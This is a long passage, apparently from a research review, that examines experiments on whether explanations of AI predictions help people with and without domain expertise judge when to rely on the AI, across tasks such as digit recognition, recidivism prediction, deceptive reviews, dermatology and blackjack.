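An earlier study from the same research group, *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021), did include people who saw no explanations, though it used only Arabic digits. According to Ford and Keane, it found that people who saw examples still recognised the network's mistakes as mistakes, but considered them less wrong than people who saw no examples did. Examples did not affect how people judged correct readings. In both experiments in *Play MNIST For Me!*,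 people who saw examples also rated the network's mistakes as more correct.

On familiar digits, examples made people worse at telling the network's correct readings from its mistakes, probably because of how the method chooses examples. It picks the training images most similar to the digit in question, so when the network misreads a 4 as a 9, the examples tend to be the nines that look most like fours, which makes the mistake look reasonable. In the fatty-food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, where people could easily recognise the food, similar photographs seemed to help them notice mistakes instead.

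Examples could mislead people far more when the digits are in a script they cannot read, such as Kannada, or they could help by showing how much a digit can vary. To find out, researchers would need a group that judges Kannada digits without examples.

Later experiments compared different kinds of examples. In *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023), for instance, 163 people judged 32 photographs, 24 of which were misclassified, using examples with or without a box around an important feature.

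*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) tested Kannada digits again, with 98 English speakers. They judged 36 of the network's readings, half of them wrong. One group saw the nearest training images, as before. The other saw images less similar to the digit but more typical of the class the network had predicted. People who saw the typical examples rated the mistakes lower (2.49 against 2.83), while the two groups rated correct readings almost identically (4.33 and 4.35). The group with typical examples also judged more readings correctly (70% against 65%) and took about 13 seconds per digit instead of 16.

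This improvement fits the idea that the nearest images make mistakes look reasonable. A typical 9 looks less like a badly written 4 than the nearest 9 does, so the mismatch is easier to see, even for someone who knows neither digit. Participants did not seem to notice the benefit, since they rated the typical examples no more helpful and trusted the system no more. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it does not show whether typical examples are better than none.

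### Perceptual expertise

Ford and Keane explain the effect of familiarity through perceptual expertise, the ability to tell similar images apart that people gain by seeing many of them. Someone who reads Arabic digits knows that a 2 can have a loop and still be a 2, while an 8 needs a closed loop at the top. Someone new to Kannada can compare a handwritten digit with the average image of its class, but does not know which differences matter. A small extra curve might be one writer's habit, or it might make the numeral a different digit.

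Research on how children learn letters supports the idea that people learn these limits from varied examples. *Letter-Like Shape Recognition in Preschool Children* describes an experiment in which five-year-olds were better at categorising letters after seeing several versions of each letter than after seeing only one. The variety helped whether the children had written the letters or only looked at them.

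Perceptual expertise also seems specific to the material people have practised on. *Expertise with unfamiliar objects is flexible to changes in task* (Searston and Tangen, 2017) compared 16 police fingerprint examiners with 16 undergraduates. Participants looked for the one fingerprint with a different pattern in an array of 40, such as a loop among whorls. The examiners succeeded 92% of the time and the students 32%. When they looked instead for an upside-down female face among male ones, or the reverse, the examiners scored 74% and the students 61%. This difference was not statistically significant, although a study this small could miss a modest advantage. The examiners also took almost twice as long as the students on the faces, which may account for some of their lead.

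In this experiment, examiners and students both took about 11 seconds on each set of fingerprints, although Ford and Keane cite it as evidence that experts are faster as well as more accurate than novices. The examiners were faster with fingerprints than with faces. *The effect of expertise, target usefulness and image structure on visual search* reports that examiners were better than novices at spotting differences between intact fingerprints but not between scrambled ones. Their advantage therefore depends on the familiar structure of a print, not on generally sharper eyesight.

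The fingerprint studies compare two groups on the same images, while Ford and Keane compared two sets of images within one group. A stronger design would have Kannada readers and English readers judge both scripts. If Kannada readers caught more of the Kannada mistakes and English readers more of the Arabic ones, the difficulty of the scripts could not explain the result. Research on reading already uses similar designs. *Long-term memory speeds encoding, independently of attention* tests native speakers of English and Hebrew on letters from both alphabets, which earlier work had found to be similar in complexity and in how efficiently people perceive them.

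*Reading ability underlies the composite effect for Arabic words* compared people who read Arabic and English with people who read only English. Participants judged whether halves of words were the same, which requires no reading, and both groups did better than chance on Arabic words. But only the Arabic readers were less distracted by the other half of a word when the two halves were misaligned, which suggests that they normally perceive the word as a whole. Ford and Keane's participants could likewise compare the shapes of Kannada digits without perceiving them as a practised reader would.

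Perceptual expertise explains why people are worse at telling unfamiliar digits apart, but not why they so often agreed with the network's mistakes. Someone who cannot tell whether a reading is right could just as well reject it or choose the middle of the scale. But participants had reason to agree, because the network had proposed the reading and the three examples resembled the digit. No group saw the reading without the examples, so the experiment cannot separate these two influences.

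## Explanations on tasks people know and tasks they do not

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared four kinds of explanation on two tasks. In one experiment, 782 people predicted whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years, and in the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending. Wang and Yin call this a difference in domain expertise, but it is closer to task familiarity because participants judged their own knowledge.

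Each participant made 32 decisions. They first made their own prediction, then saw the AI model's prediction, and then made a final one. A control group saw only the model's prediction, while the other participants also saw one of four types of explanation:

- *Feature importance* lists the facts that matter most to the model, such as a defendant's age or number of earlier offences.
- *Feature contribution* shows how strongly each fact counted for or against this particular prediction.
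- *Nearest neighbours* are the most similar cases in the training data.
- A *counterfactual* describes a change that would have reversed the prediction, such as two fewer earlier offences.

Wang and Yin tested whether each type of explanation helped people understand the model, notice its uncertainty and calibrate their trust in it. To measure understanding, they asked people questions about the model after the last decision, some with right answers and some about how well people felt they understood it. To test whether people noticed uncertainty, they included both high-confidence and low-confidence predictions. In this study, calibrated trust means accepting correct predictions and rejecting wrong ones, so it describes reliance rather than the attitude that a trust questionnaire measures.

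When a task has only two possible answers, calibrated trust equals the accuracy of people's final decisions, which can rise even if people get no better at telling correct AI predictions from incorrect ones. Wang and Yin also measured overtrust and undertrust, their terms for overreliance and underreliance. These measures help show whether that ability improved.

### Reoffending and forest cover

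Many of the explanations failed all three tests on the forest cover task. On the reoffending task, feature contribution passed more tests than the other types. *Are Explanations Helpful?* reports that counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibrated trust even on the reoffending task, although they supposedly resemble the way people explain decisions.

Wang and Yin's 2022 paper *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* extended the study with a third experiment, which used a more complex model. Feature contribution explanations again did better than the other types on the task people felt they knew. A list of contributions can describe a model exactly if the model just adds up its inputs, but it only approximates a complex model in which the inputs affect one another. The approximation was apparently good enough for feature contribution explanations to keep their advantage.

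The tasks may have produced different results because most people have some expectations about crime but not about forest cover. If a display shows that five earlier offences counted towards a prediction of reoffending, people can compare this with what they would have guessed. Counterfactuals may help less because they show where the model's answer changes, but not whether it should change there.

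Besides familiarity, the two experiments differed in their participants, their records and the data used to train their models, whereas Ford and Keane showed familiar and unfamiliar numerals to the same participants. The forest experiment was also smaller. With five groups of equal size, it would have had about 112 people in each, compared with about 156 in the reoffending experiment, so its estimates would be about 18% less precise and it would be more likely to miss a small benefit. That difference is probably too small to explain why many explanations failed every test.

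Participants in both experiments also had to answer before seeing the model's prediction. Spillner and colleagues point out that some studies show the prediction immediately. The control group followed the same procedure, so answering first does not bias the comparison, but the explanations might have had different effects on people who saw the prediction immediately.

A more serious problem is that people who feel they know about crime may be poor at predicting it. The 83% figure shows only that reoffending felt more familiar. Most people have opinions about why offenders return to crime, drawn from the news or films, but they rarely find out what happened to a particular defendant two years later, so they get little chance to correct a wrong opinion. An explanation that matches such an opinion could make a prediction more convincing without making it easier to judge.

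Explanations can fail even when the subject sounds familiar. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) studied predictive policing, in which software forecasts crime, and found that no form of explanation helped people reach an appropriate level of trust.

### Calculating what an explanation could add

An explanation can fail to improve decisions because people ignored useful information in it, because it contained none, or because people already knew the information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) develops a method for distinguishing these causes, which can't be done from the lack of improvement alone. As motivation, the paper cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 370 results on AI-assisted decisions, in which adding explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

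The method treats a decision as a bet with known payoffs. It requires a list of possible states of the world (the patient has the disease or does not), a list of actions, a payoff *u* for each combination of action and state, and the probability of each state. Guo and colleagues then imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each state occurs alongside each piece of information, and who always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. If this decision-maker sees information V, their average payoff is

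R(V) = E[ max over actions *a* of E( *u*(*a*, state) | V ) ].

The inner expectation is the average payoff of an action given what the decision-maker has seen, and the outer one averages over everything they might see. The other quantities are differences between such averages. In the table, X is the complete input, such as a whole scan or the full text of a review. Z is the explanation, and H is the decision people make without it.

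| Quantity | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | R(∅) | Best average payoff when every case gets the same action |
| Benchmark | R(X) | Best average payoff for someone who uses the input perfectly |
| Theoretic value | R(X) − R(∅) | The most that better use of the input could add |
| Human-complementary value | R(X) − R(H) | The part of the benchmark that people's own decisions do not already capture |
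| Explanation's own complementary value | R(H, Z) − R(H) | What the explanation by itself adds to people's decisions |
| Behavioural value | B(with Z) − B(without Z) | The change in real people's average payoff when they get the explanation |

The formula for theoretic value does not include the explanation. Software computes an explanation from the input and the prediction, so someone who had already learned everything they could from those two would learn nothing new from it. Guo and colleagues prove this with a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing information cannot make it more informative. An explanation can therefore help real people only when they miss something in the input or fail to use it well.

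R(H) is the payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees only what people decided and knows how often such decisions are right. The method therefore measures the information in people's decisions, including information they misuse. This is easy to confuse with people's accuracy, but if people were wrong every time, R(H) would be perfect, because the ideal decision-maker would do the opposite.

### A worked example

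Guo and colleagues illustrate the method with a physician who decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Skipping it scores a fixed amount, here 0.5. In an invented example, 100 patients have had a scan.

| Scan | Patients | With the disease | Total payoff if all have a biopsy | Total payoff if none do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious shadow | 30 | 27 | 27 | 15 |
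| Faint shadow | 20 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| No shadow | 50 | 3 | 3 | 25 |

Without the scans, the physician has to make the same choice for all 100 patients. Ordering biopsies for everyone yields 45 in total and ordering none yields 50, so R(∅) is 0.50 per patient. A physician who read the scans perfectly would order biopsies only for the two groups with shadows, for a total of 27 + 15 + 25 = 67. R(X) is therefore 0.67, and the theoretic value is the difference, 0.17.

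If the physician notices only the obvious shadows, they order 30 biopsies, which yield 27, and skip 70, which yield 35, for a total of 62. An ideal decision-maker who saw only these choices could not improve on them, because just 18 of the 70 skipped patients have the disease. R(H) is 0.62, so the human-complementary value is 0.05.

One explanation marks only the obvious shadows, and another marks only the faint ones. Used alone, the first raises the ideal decision-maker's payoff from 0.50 to 0.62, while the second raises it only to 0.55 because it does not distinguish an obvious shadow from a clear scan. But the first adds nothing to what the physician already sees. The second, combined with the physician's decisions, raises the payoff to 0.67 because it supplies all the information the physician was missing. A researcher who scored the explanations separately from the physician would therefore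 choose the first.

The last step is an experiment that compares physicians' performance with and without the explanation, which here is the marks on faint shadows. If physicians averaged 0.62 without the marks and 0.64 with them, the behavioural value would be 0.02, or two fifths of the 0.05 available. They would have left most of the explanation's information unused.

Guo and colleagues also applied the method to hospital records and chest X-rays, using blood tests to determine who had heart dysfunction. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline, so there was much to gain from reading the images well. Explanations based on similar cases carried more information on their own than feature-based ones, but none of the four types tested added much to the human decisions. However, the researchers inferred those decisions by applying rules to radiology reports, rather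 than having physicians make them in an experiment.

### Judging sentiment and spotting deception

The method is more informative about two experiments with real participants, both on online reviews. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) investigated whether explanations could help a person and an AI together outperform either one alone. Earlier studies had found that explanations improved decisions only when the AI alone was already better than both the person and the team. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, with highlighted words as explanations. Some saw highlights supporting the AI's answer, some saw highlights supporting both answers, and some saw a display that switched between these two kinds. Others saw highlights chosen by an expert.

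In the other experiment, Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones. One group saw two similar reviews as examples, another saw the words that most influenced the classifier, and a third saw randomly highlighted words.

In the data pooled by Berger and colleagues, people judged sentiment well without help (88% correct on book reviews) but could hardly detect deception at all (51% on hotel reviews). Guo and colleagues estimated how much each explanation changed accuracy:

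| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Important words | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Random words | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Sentiment of book reviews | Words for the AI's answer | +1 | 0 to 2 |
| Sentiment of book reviews | Words for both answers | 0 | −1 to 1 |
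| Sentiment of book reviews | Switching display | +1 | 0 to 2 |
| Sentiment of book reviews | Expert's words | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | Words for the AI's answer | −1 | −2 to 0 |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | Words for both answers | −2 | −3 to −1 |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | Switching display | −1 | −2 to 0 |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | Expert's words | 0 | −1 to 1 |

On the hotel reviews, people's own decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value. The important words and the similar reviews could each supply roughly a quarter to two fifths of what people were missing, and both improved accuracy. On sentiment, some highlights were quite informative on their own, such as the words supporting the AI's answer for book reviews, which carried about half of the theoretic value. But almost none of the explanations added anything to what people had already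 learned from the text, like the marks on obvious shadows in the worked example. Guo and colleagues conclude that their method would have predicted the disappointing results on sentiment before Bansal and colleagues ran the experiment.

That conclusion is reasonable for sentiment. The gains on hotel reviews are harder to interpret, because random highlighting raised accuracy by 7 points and its interval overlaps those of the real explanations. Ten random words give little evidence of whether a review is deceptive. They may have prompted people to read more carefully, or made the AI look more credible, so that people accepted more of its answers. That would have raised accuracy, because the AI was far better than people at this task. The difference between highlighting important and random words, about 3 points, is a better estimate of how much the content of the highlights helped, though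 the true difference could be zero.

The benchmarks are also estimates. Nearly every review is unique, so an ideal decision-maker who treated each one as its own category could memorise the labels and score perfectly. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues grouped similar reviews into clusters, learned the probabilities from half of the data and checked them on the other half. But participants read the original reviews rather than the clusters, so they might do better than the benchmark, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. The benchmark also assumes that people know nothing relevant beyond the input. The researchers can test this by checking whether adding people's decisions to the input improves the ideal decision-maker's payoff.

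Their theory also suggests why explanations did so little on forest cover, where people had plenty to learn. Guo and colleagues describe an uninformed decision-maker who knows nothing about how the input relates to the outcome or how often the model is right. This person cannot judge the prediction or an explanation that lists inputs, and could benefit only from information about the answer itself, such as the probability that the model is correct. Someone with partial knowledge can do more, for instance check whether the highlighted facts are ones they would have used. So an explanation can help only people who have something left to learn and know enough to use what it provides. Most people have little left to learn about judging book reviews, and they know too little about forest cover to use an explanation.

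### When the task is hard for people

The difficulty of a task depends partly on what determines the right answer. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) distinguishes tasks in which people define the right answer from tasks in which an outside event settles it. Sentiment is close to the first kind, since a review is positive if readers understand it that way. Reoffending and deception are of the second kind. A fake review, for example, is still fake if readers believe it. In tasks of the second kind, an AI can find patterns that people would never have guessed, and people may not know how to use them.

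Difficulty also depends on the person. Liu and colleagues note that judging the sentiment of English reviews may be easy for a native speaker and hard for someone still learning the language. Describing a task as easy or familiar is therefore also a claim about the participants.

On hard tasks, people usually do better with an AI than without one, but worse than the AI alone. Liu and colleagues found this pattern across earlier studies of reoffending, deceptive reviews, income and low blood oxygen. They cite as a notable exception an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people working with an AI did better than the AI alone at judging sentiment and answering law school admission test questions. Bansal and colleagues had chosen an AI about as accurate as the participants. When an AI is far more accurate than a person, overruling it is more likely to introduce a mistake than to fix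 one.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) compared people working alone, with an AI's prediction, and with both a prediction and an explanation. The AI's accuracy was the strongest predictor of how accurate people were. Participants could tell correct predictions from wrong ones to some extent, but explanations did not significantly change this ability.

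Liu and colleagues suspected that most experiments make AI look better than it would in practice. Researchers usually train and test a model on cases from the same source, but in practice it may be used on people unlike those in its training data. They therefore tested participants on cases that resembled the training data and cases that didn't. For example, one model was trained on older defendants and also used to make predictions about younger ones. Two of the datasets concerned reoffending. With the third, participants guessed someone's profession from a short biography, which is much easier.

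On cases like those in the training data, people with AI help did worse than the AI alone in all three datasets. On unusual cases, they sometimes did slightly better than the AI at predicting reoffending. They also accepted fewer of its wrong predictions on this task, and Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be better at catching the AI's mistakes on unusual cases. But people agreed with the AI less often overall on these cases, so some of the improvement may reflect a general reluctance to accept its answers.

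People showed the opposite pattern with the biographies. They agreed with the AI less often on ordinary cases, where its training should have helped it most, than on unusual ones. Liu and colleagues note that people may have more intuitions about professions than about reoffending, and they link the low agreement to how poorly people with AI help did on the ordinary cases. If that is right, familiarity can make people rely too little on an AI, because they trust their own impression of a biography and overrule the AI when it is more accurate.

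The researchers also built interactive explanations, which let people change a fact about the case, such as a defendant's age, and see how the prediction changed. On both reoffending datasets, people with this tool were more likely to find the AI's help useful while making decisions. On one of them, they also found the training before the task more useful. Liu and colleagues report no such increase for the biographies, perhaps because people who can recognise a profession from the text have less reason to experiment.

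However, people's decisions did not improve. In an exploratory analysis, participants with the interactive tool were more likely to focus on demographic facts such as age and race, and less likely to identify the facts that most affected the model's predictions. They also made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI. The tool let them test whichever facts they already thought important, and Liu and colleagues warn that this can reinforce existing biases. The same expectations about crime that may have helped Wang and Yin's participants use feature contributions could have misled people here if they were inaccurate.

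### What people want to know about a decision

The experiments described so far asked people to judge a case. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead asked people to imagine that an AI had made a decision about them. In 2022, 698 people in the United States each read one of six scenarios: a refused loan, a medical diagnosis with good or bad news, a driving app that predicted a late arrival, or a film recommendation that did or did not suit them.

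Participants then ranked six explanations of the decision. A complete explanation listed every cause. A counterfactual described what would have changed the outcome. Two others contrasted the participant with someone else who got the opposite result or with the participant's own past. The last two described a similar person with the same result, one briefly and one in full.

Overall, people ranked the complete explanation highest for trust, usefulness, understandability and sufficient detail, and the brief comparison with a similar person lowest on all four. But the order changed with the scenario. For the refused loan, people preferred the counterfactual and the contrast with a successful applicant, probably because both suggest what to do next. For the late arrival, a contrast with an ordinary day, when there had been no snow and traffic flowed well, did about as well as the complete explanation.

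People also judged explanations by whether they mentioned the facts they thought mattered. In written comments, 135 participants gave this reason, more often on everyday subjects. In the loan scenario, 17 comments mentioned employment and 17 mentioned income, and one person wrote that nothing else mattered. Comments on the two film scenarios mentioned browsing history 53 times. Comments on the two medical scenarios named specific medical facts much less often. People who felt they knew how a decision should work seem to have checked the explanation against that belief, but they had less to check it against on medical questions.

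The ratings support this interpretation. Participants in the medical scenarios felt less able to make sense of the information themselves than those in almost all the other scenarios, yet they found the complete explanation more understandable than participants in other scenarios did. This is surprising if one expects people to want short explanations of difficult subjects. Perhaps they could not tell which facts mattered and preferred to see them all. They may also have taken the amount of detail as a sign of competence, which would make the explanation more plausible but its content no easier to judge.

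Individual traits had smaller effects. People with more education found the complete explanation easier to understand. The brief comparison with a similar person was unpopular overall, but people who felt less able to interpret the decision found it more useful than others did. Ahn and colleagues also traced indirect effects of age and sex, which influence how people make decisions and therefore how they approach an explanation. For example, younger people were more likely to avoid making decisions (a standardised coefficient of 0.14), and people who avoided decisions felt less able to interpret them (−0.11). The product, an indirect effect of about −0.015, is too small to guide the design of an explanation for younger people.

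The strongest predictor of how people rated an explanation was whether they felt it had helped them understand the decision. This finding is nearly circular, because both are opinions about the same text. Experiments by Buçinca and colleagues showed that such opinions are a poor guide to performance. Ahn and colleagues did not measure decisions, and their scenarios did not include wrong predictions that participants could have caught. Their results are therefore evidence about which explanations people find plausible on familiar and unfamiliar subjects, but not about whether people can use those explanations to reject a wrong decision.

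## Experts and novices given the same AI advice

Wang and Yin compared two tasks, so the records and the models changed along with people's familiarity. Another approach is to keep the material the same by giving identical predictions to people who know a subject and people who don't, although the two groups may differ in other ways, such as experience with computers. Three experiments from 2020 to 2022 used this approach or a variant of it, and their results seem to conflict.

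### Insects, chess and loans

In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed 116 people 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a name from a simulated classifier. The experts had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, and most of the novices were students in computing subjects. Only 19 of the 40 names (47.5%) were right. As an explanation, each photograph also had highlights where an entomologist had marked the parts she would use to identify the animal, so the highlights were sensible even when the name was wrong. Participants were told to consult the highlights if they did not recognise the animal, which may have encouraged novices to accept wrong names.

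Some participants saw all the right names first and others saw all the wrong ones first. All of them rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs. The published test statistics imply a large effect of expertise on average trust (a partial eta squared of about 0.27), a smaller effect of order (0.14), and an interaction between the two (0.20). Experts who saw the errors first trusted the system less than every other group did, and all the significant differences between groups involved them. Nourani and colleagues conclude that early errors give experts a bad first impression, while novices rely on the system too much because they cannot detect its errors. The novices also overestimated the system's accuracy.

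Average trust is a poor test of whether first impressions biased the experts, because a large difference could arise without any bias. An expert whose trust simply matched the share of right names so far would average 80% over the eight ratings if the right names came first and 17% if the wrong ones did. Changes in trust are better evidence. The running share falls from 100% to 47.5% in one order and rises from 0% to 47.5% in the other, so unbiased experts should have changed their ratings by similar amounts in opposite directions. But those who saw the right names first changed theirs significantly more, which suggests that early errors had a lasting negative effect on trust.

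Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, built an AI adviser, apparently for chess, and combined an online experiment with a survey. People with more expertise trusted the adviser less. According to Ford and Keane, explanations raised trust among experts but not among non-experts. These findings are compatible because experts can start out more sceptical and still gain more trust from an explanation. Bayer and colleagues conclude that explanations are vital for experts and may be overrated for novices. However, greater trust is an improvement only if the advice is reliable.

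In an experiment by Dikmen and Burns (2022), summarised by Ford and Keane, non-experts made lending decisions with an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Some participants also received information about why a given factor matters to the decision. They made fewer risky investments than the others, sometimes against the assistant's advice, and reported less trust in it. Professional training cannot explain the difference, since all the participants were non-experts. However, the information may have made people more cautious without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

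### How the system's accuracy could reverse the effect

Knowledge might lower trust in some experiments and raise it in others because it helps people see how accurate a system is. Let *a* be the share of the AI's answers that are correct. H and F are again the shares of correct and wrong answers that a person accepts. To that person, the AI appears to be right on this share of its answers:

apparent accuracy = *a*H + (1 − *a*)F

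If every mistake that people missed counts as accepted, Ford and Keane's results for digits give rough estimates of H and F. H is nearly 100% and F is 23% for familiar digits, compared with 90% and 57% for unfamiliar ones.

| AI's true accuracy | Apparent accuracy, familiar material | Apparent accuracy, unfamiliar material |
|---|---|---|
| 47.5% (the insect classifier) | 60% | 73% |
| 75% | 81% | 82% |
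| 96% (the digit networks in ordinary use) | 97% | 89% |

With these values, the two columns cross at a true accuracy of about 77%. People who know the material judge the system to be worse than others do below that point, and better above it. The insect classifier fits this pattern, since experts trusted it less and novices overestimated it. The lending experiment also fits, at least in direction, because the assistant was faulty.

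But the formula does not fit the digits experiment so well. The network should have seemed more accurate on the Kannada digits than on the Arabic ones, yet trust did not differ significantly between them, perhaps because people do not turn a count of mistakes into a trust score very precisely. The formula also cannot explain why explanations raised trust only among experts in the study by Bayer and colleagues, unless the explanations changed which answers people accepted.

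Experts can also compare an explanation with what they already know. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness to the model from its alignment with domain knowledge. Experts' trust increased with alignment, and all of these results were statistically significant. Laypeople's trust tended to increase with faithfulness, but not all of those results were significant. The pattern appeared with medical images of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), where the groups already differed in expertise, and with male and female monarch butterflies, where the researchers created the two groups. The butterfly result makes it less likely that some other difference between doctors and laypeople caused the pattern.

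If experts judge a model by how well its explanations match what they already know, they may trust a wrong prediction more because its explanation looks familiar. They may also trust the model less when its prediction rests on a real pattern but the explanation is unfamiliar. Expertise would then help people judge when to trust the model only where explanations that match expert knowledge tend to accompany correct predictions.

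### Journalists and crowdworkers

*The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) compared 406 crowdworkers with 27 journalists. Participants judged whether each of eight news items was true, saw a truthfulness rating that supposedly came from an AI, and judged the item again. The researchers had scripted the ratings so that six were right and two were wrong.

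One group saw only the rating. A second also saw highlighted passages and a readability score, and a third saw a free-text explanation instead. People, not a model, produced the highlights and the explanations. Schmitt and colleagues call the free-text explanations an idealised version of what a future system might offer, so a real system's explanations could help less.

| | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
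|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 73% | 82% |
| Journalists | 88% | 89% |

The AI alone was right 75% of the time. It helped the crowdworkers considerably, but the journalists were already more accurate than the AI and did not improve significantly. With free-text explanations, the crowdworkers' accuracy no longer differed significantly from the journalists'. But only ten journalists saw those explanations, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

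Both groups rejected some of the wrong ratings. To reach 82%, crowdworkers had to judge an average of about 6.6 of the eight items correctly. The AI was right on only six, so they must have rejected at least 28% of its wrong ratings. The same calculation gives at least 56% for the journalists. Schmitt and colleagues also found directly that journalists followed the wrong ratings much less often. For the two wrong ratings, the researchers chose a clearly true story and a clearly fake one to make the errors easier to notice. Subtler errors might have misled more people in both groups.

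Journalists reported less trust than crowdworkers when they saw the rating alone or with highlights, but the difference was not significant with free-text explanations. Explanations raised trust in both groups, though for journalists the increase was significant only in the questionnaire at the end, not in the ratings after each item. The increase among crowdworkers seems to conflict with what Bayer and colleagues found for novices. One possible reason is that most adults can follow a paragraph about a news story, while advice in a specialised field may mean little to someone who doesn't know the field.

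The researchers also asked participants to rate their own media literacy, such as how well they evaluate sources and search for information. Without AI help, crowdworkers with high scores were about as accurate as those with low scores, and less accurate than journalists with similar scores. With the AI, accuracy tended to rise with self-rated literacy among both crowdworkers and journalists.

*Effective transparency is inevitable for AI in intelligent decision support* (2025), an article from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, describes a follow-up fact-checking experiment in which explanations did not consistently improve accuracy and could make people overconfident.

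### Dermatologists and blackjack players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested explanations that people can edit. A concept bottleneck model first estimates, from 0 to 1, whether each concept on a list is present in an image. For a skin condition, the concepts include "plaque" and "scale". It then predicts a label from those estimates alone. People can move a slider to correct an estimate and see whether the label changes.

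Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology, both consultants and trainees, each judged ten photographs of either melanoma, a skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right on seven of the ten. All twelve experts could edit its concepts, but five never did. When experts left the concepts alone, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time. When they edited at least one, they agreed with its original diagnosis 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues report the first figure as 81%, 11 points above the model's accuracy, and interpret it as a sign of too much trust. They suggest that editing brought trust more in line with the model's accuracy.

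The evidence for this is weak because the percentages compare cases, not two groups of experts. Experts edited concepts in about 32 of the 120 judgements, and the other 88 include many by experts who edited concepts for other photographs. If experts used the sliders when a diagnosis looked wrong, they would have agreed less often in those cases even if editing had no effect on trust. The model may also have been right on more than 70% of the cases they did not edit.

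The experts may also have reached many of the same diagnoses as the model independently. They reported giving little weight to its predictions, but no one judged the photographs without it. Overall, they were right 78.3% of the time and agreed with the model's original diagnosis 77.5% of the time. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, this means they accepted about 90% of the model's correct diagnoses and about half of its wrong ones. Half is a lot for specialists, but they had a single photograph and no patient history, so they might have made some of the same mistakes alone.

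The 104 lay participants, mostly university staff and students, played the card game blackjack. They ranged from novices to skilled players. A model recommended each move, and Furby and colleagues counted a move as correct if it followed a standard strategy guide. In testing, one version of the model was right 98.9% of the time, and a deliberately weakened version was right 81.3% of the time.

Players agreed with the model's original recommendation 77.1% of the time, almost exactly as often as the dermatologists did. This looks like overreliance for the dermatologists but underreliance for the players, mainly because the blackjack models were more accurate. Players rejected about a fifth of the better model's recommendations, and nearly all of the rejected ones must have been correct. Some players may have preferred their own strategy.

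Players chose the correct move more often when they could see the concepts but not edit them. With the better model, they were right 91.0% of the time with concepts and 84.6% without. With the weaker model, they were right 81.4% of the time with concepts and 78.1% without. They also agreed with the models more often when shown concepts. Each group had only about 13 people, and the combined improvement was barely significant (p = 0.042, one-sided test). Players were right 74.4% of the time in their one game without AI, so they may have improved only by accepting more recommendations.

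Letting people edit the concepts did not significantly improve accuracy in either study. In the roughly 60 moves where players made edits, their agreement rose from 76.7% with the model's original recommendation to 83.3% with its final one. For the dermatologists, agreement was 65.6% with both. Furby and colleagues write that the dermatologists' agreement increased after editing, but their higher figure counts agreement with any label the model gave for the photograph, before or after an edit, so it could not have gone down.

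The two studies do not isolate the effect of expertise, because they also differed in their tasks, models and number of possible answers. Even among the lay participants, those with more blackjack experience tended to have more computing experience, so either kind of experience could explain a difference between skilled and unskilled players.

### Experience with AI

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) studied people with different levels of AI experience on the same tasks. The 128 participants, recruited online, viewed seven charts or images explaining models that, for example, assessed credit risk or predicted demand for rental bikes. They saw each display once by itself and once with a written explanation from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The written explanations raised average trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01 on a five-point scale, and how well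 people felt they understood the model from 3.61 to 3.96.

People who used AI more often gained more trust from the written explanations, about 0.19 points more on a five-point scale for each step up in frequency of use. But people who more often used tools for explaining AI models gained less, by about 0.13 points per step. These users already reported more trust and understanding on average, so they had less room to rise. They may also have been able to read the charts without help.

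The study cannot show how newcomers to AI respond, because 95% of the participants used it at least weekly. Surprisingly, 59% also reported using explanation tools that often, though some of them may have been thinking of ordinary chatbots, which explain things but are not tools for analysing a model.

Truss and colleagues did not measure what participants knew about credit, bike rentals or the other subjects. They chose tasks that people could understand without expertise and excluded people with doctorates. These choices limit the influence of domain expertise but do not remove it, since frequent AI users could also have known more about the subjects.

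The researchers also did not test whether people trusted correct predictions more than wrong ones, so the additional trust may not have been justified. At least one of the written explanations also gave people a reason to trust the system that was unrelated to the prediction. Alongside a heatmap marking a suspected defect on a circuit board, people read that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. The researchers had instructed the language model to mention such improvements where available.

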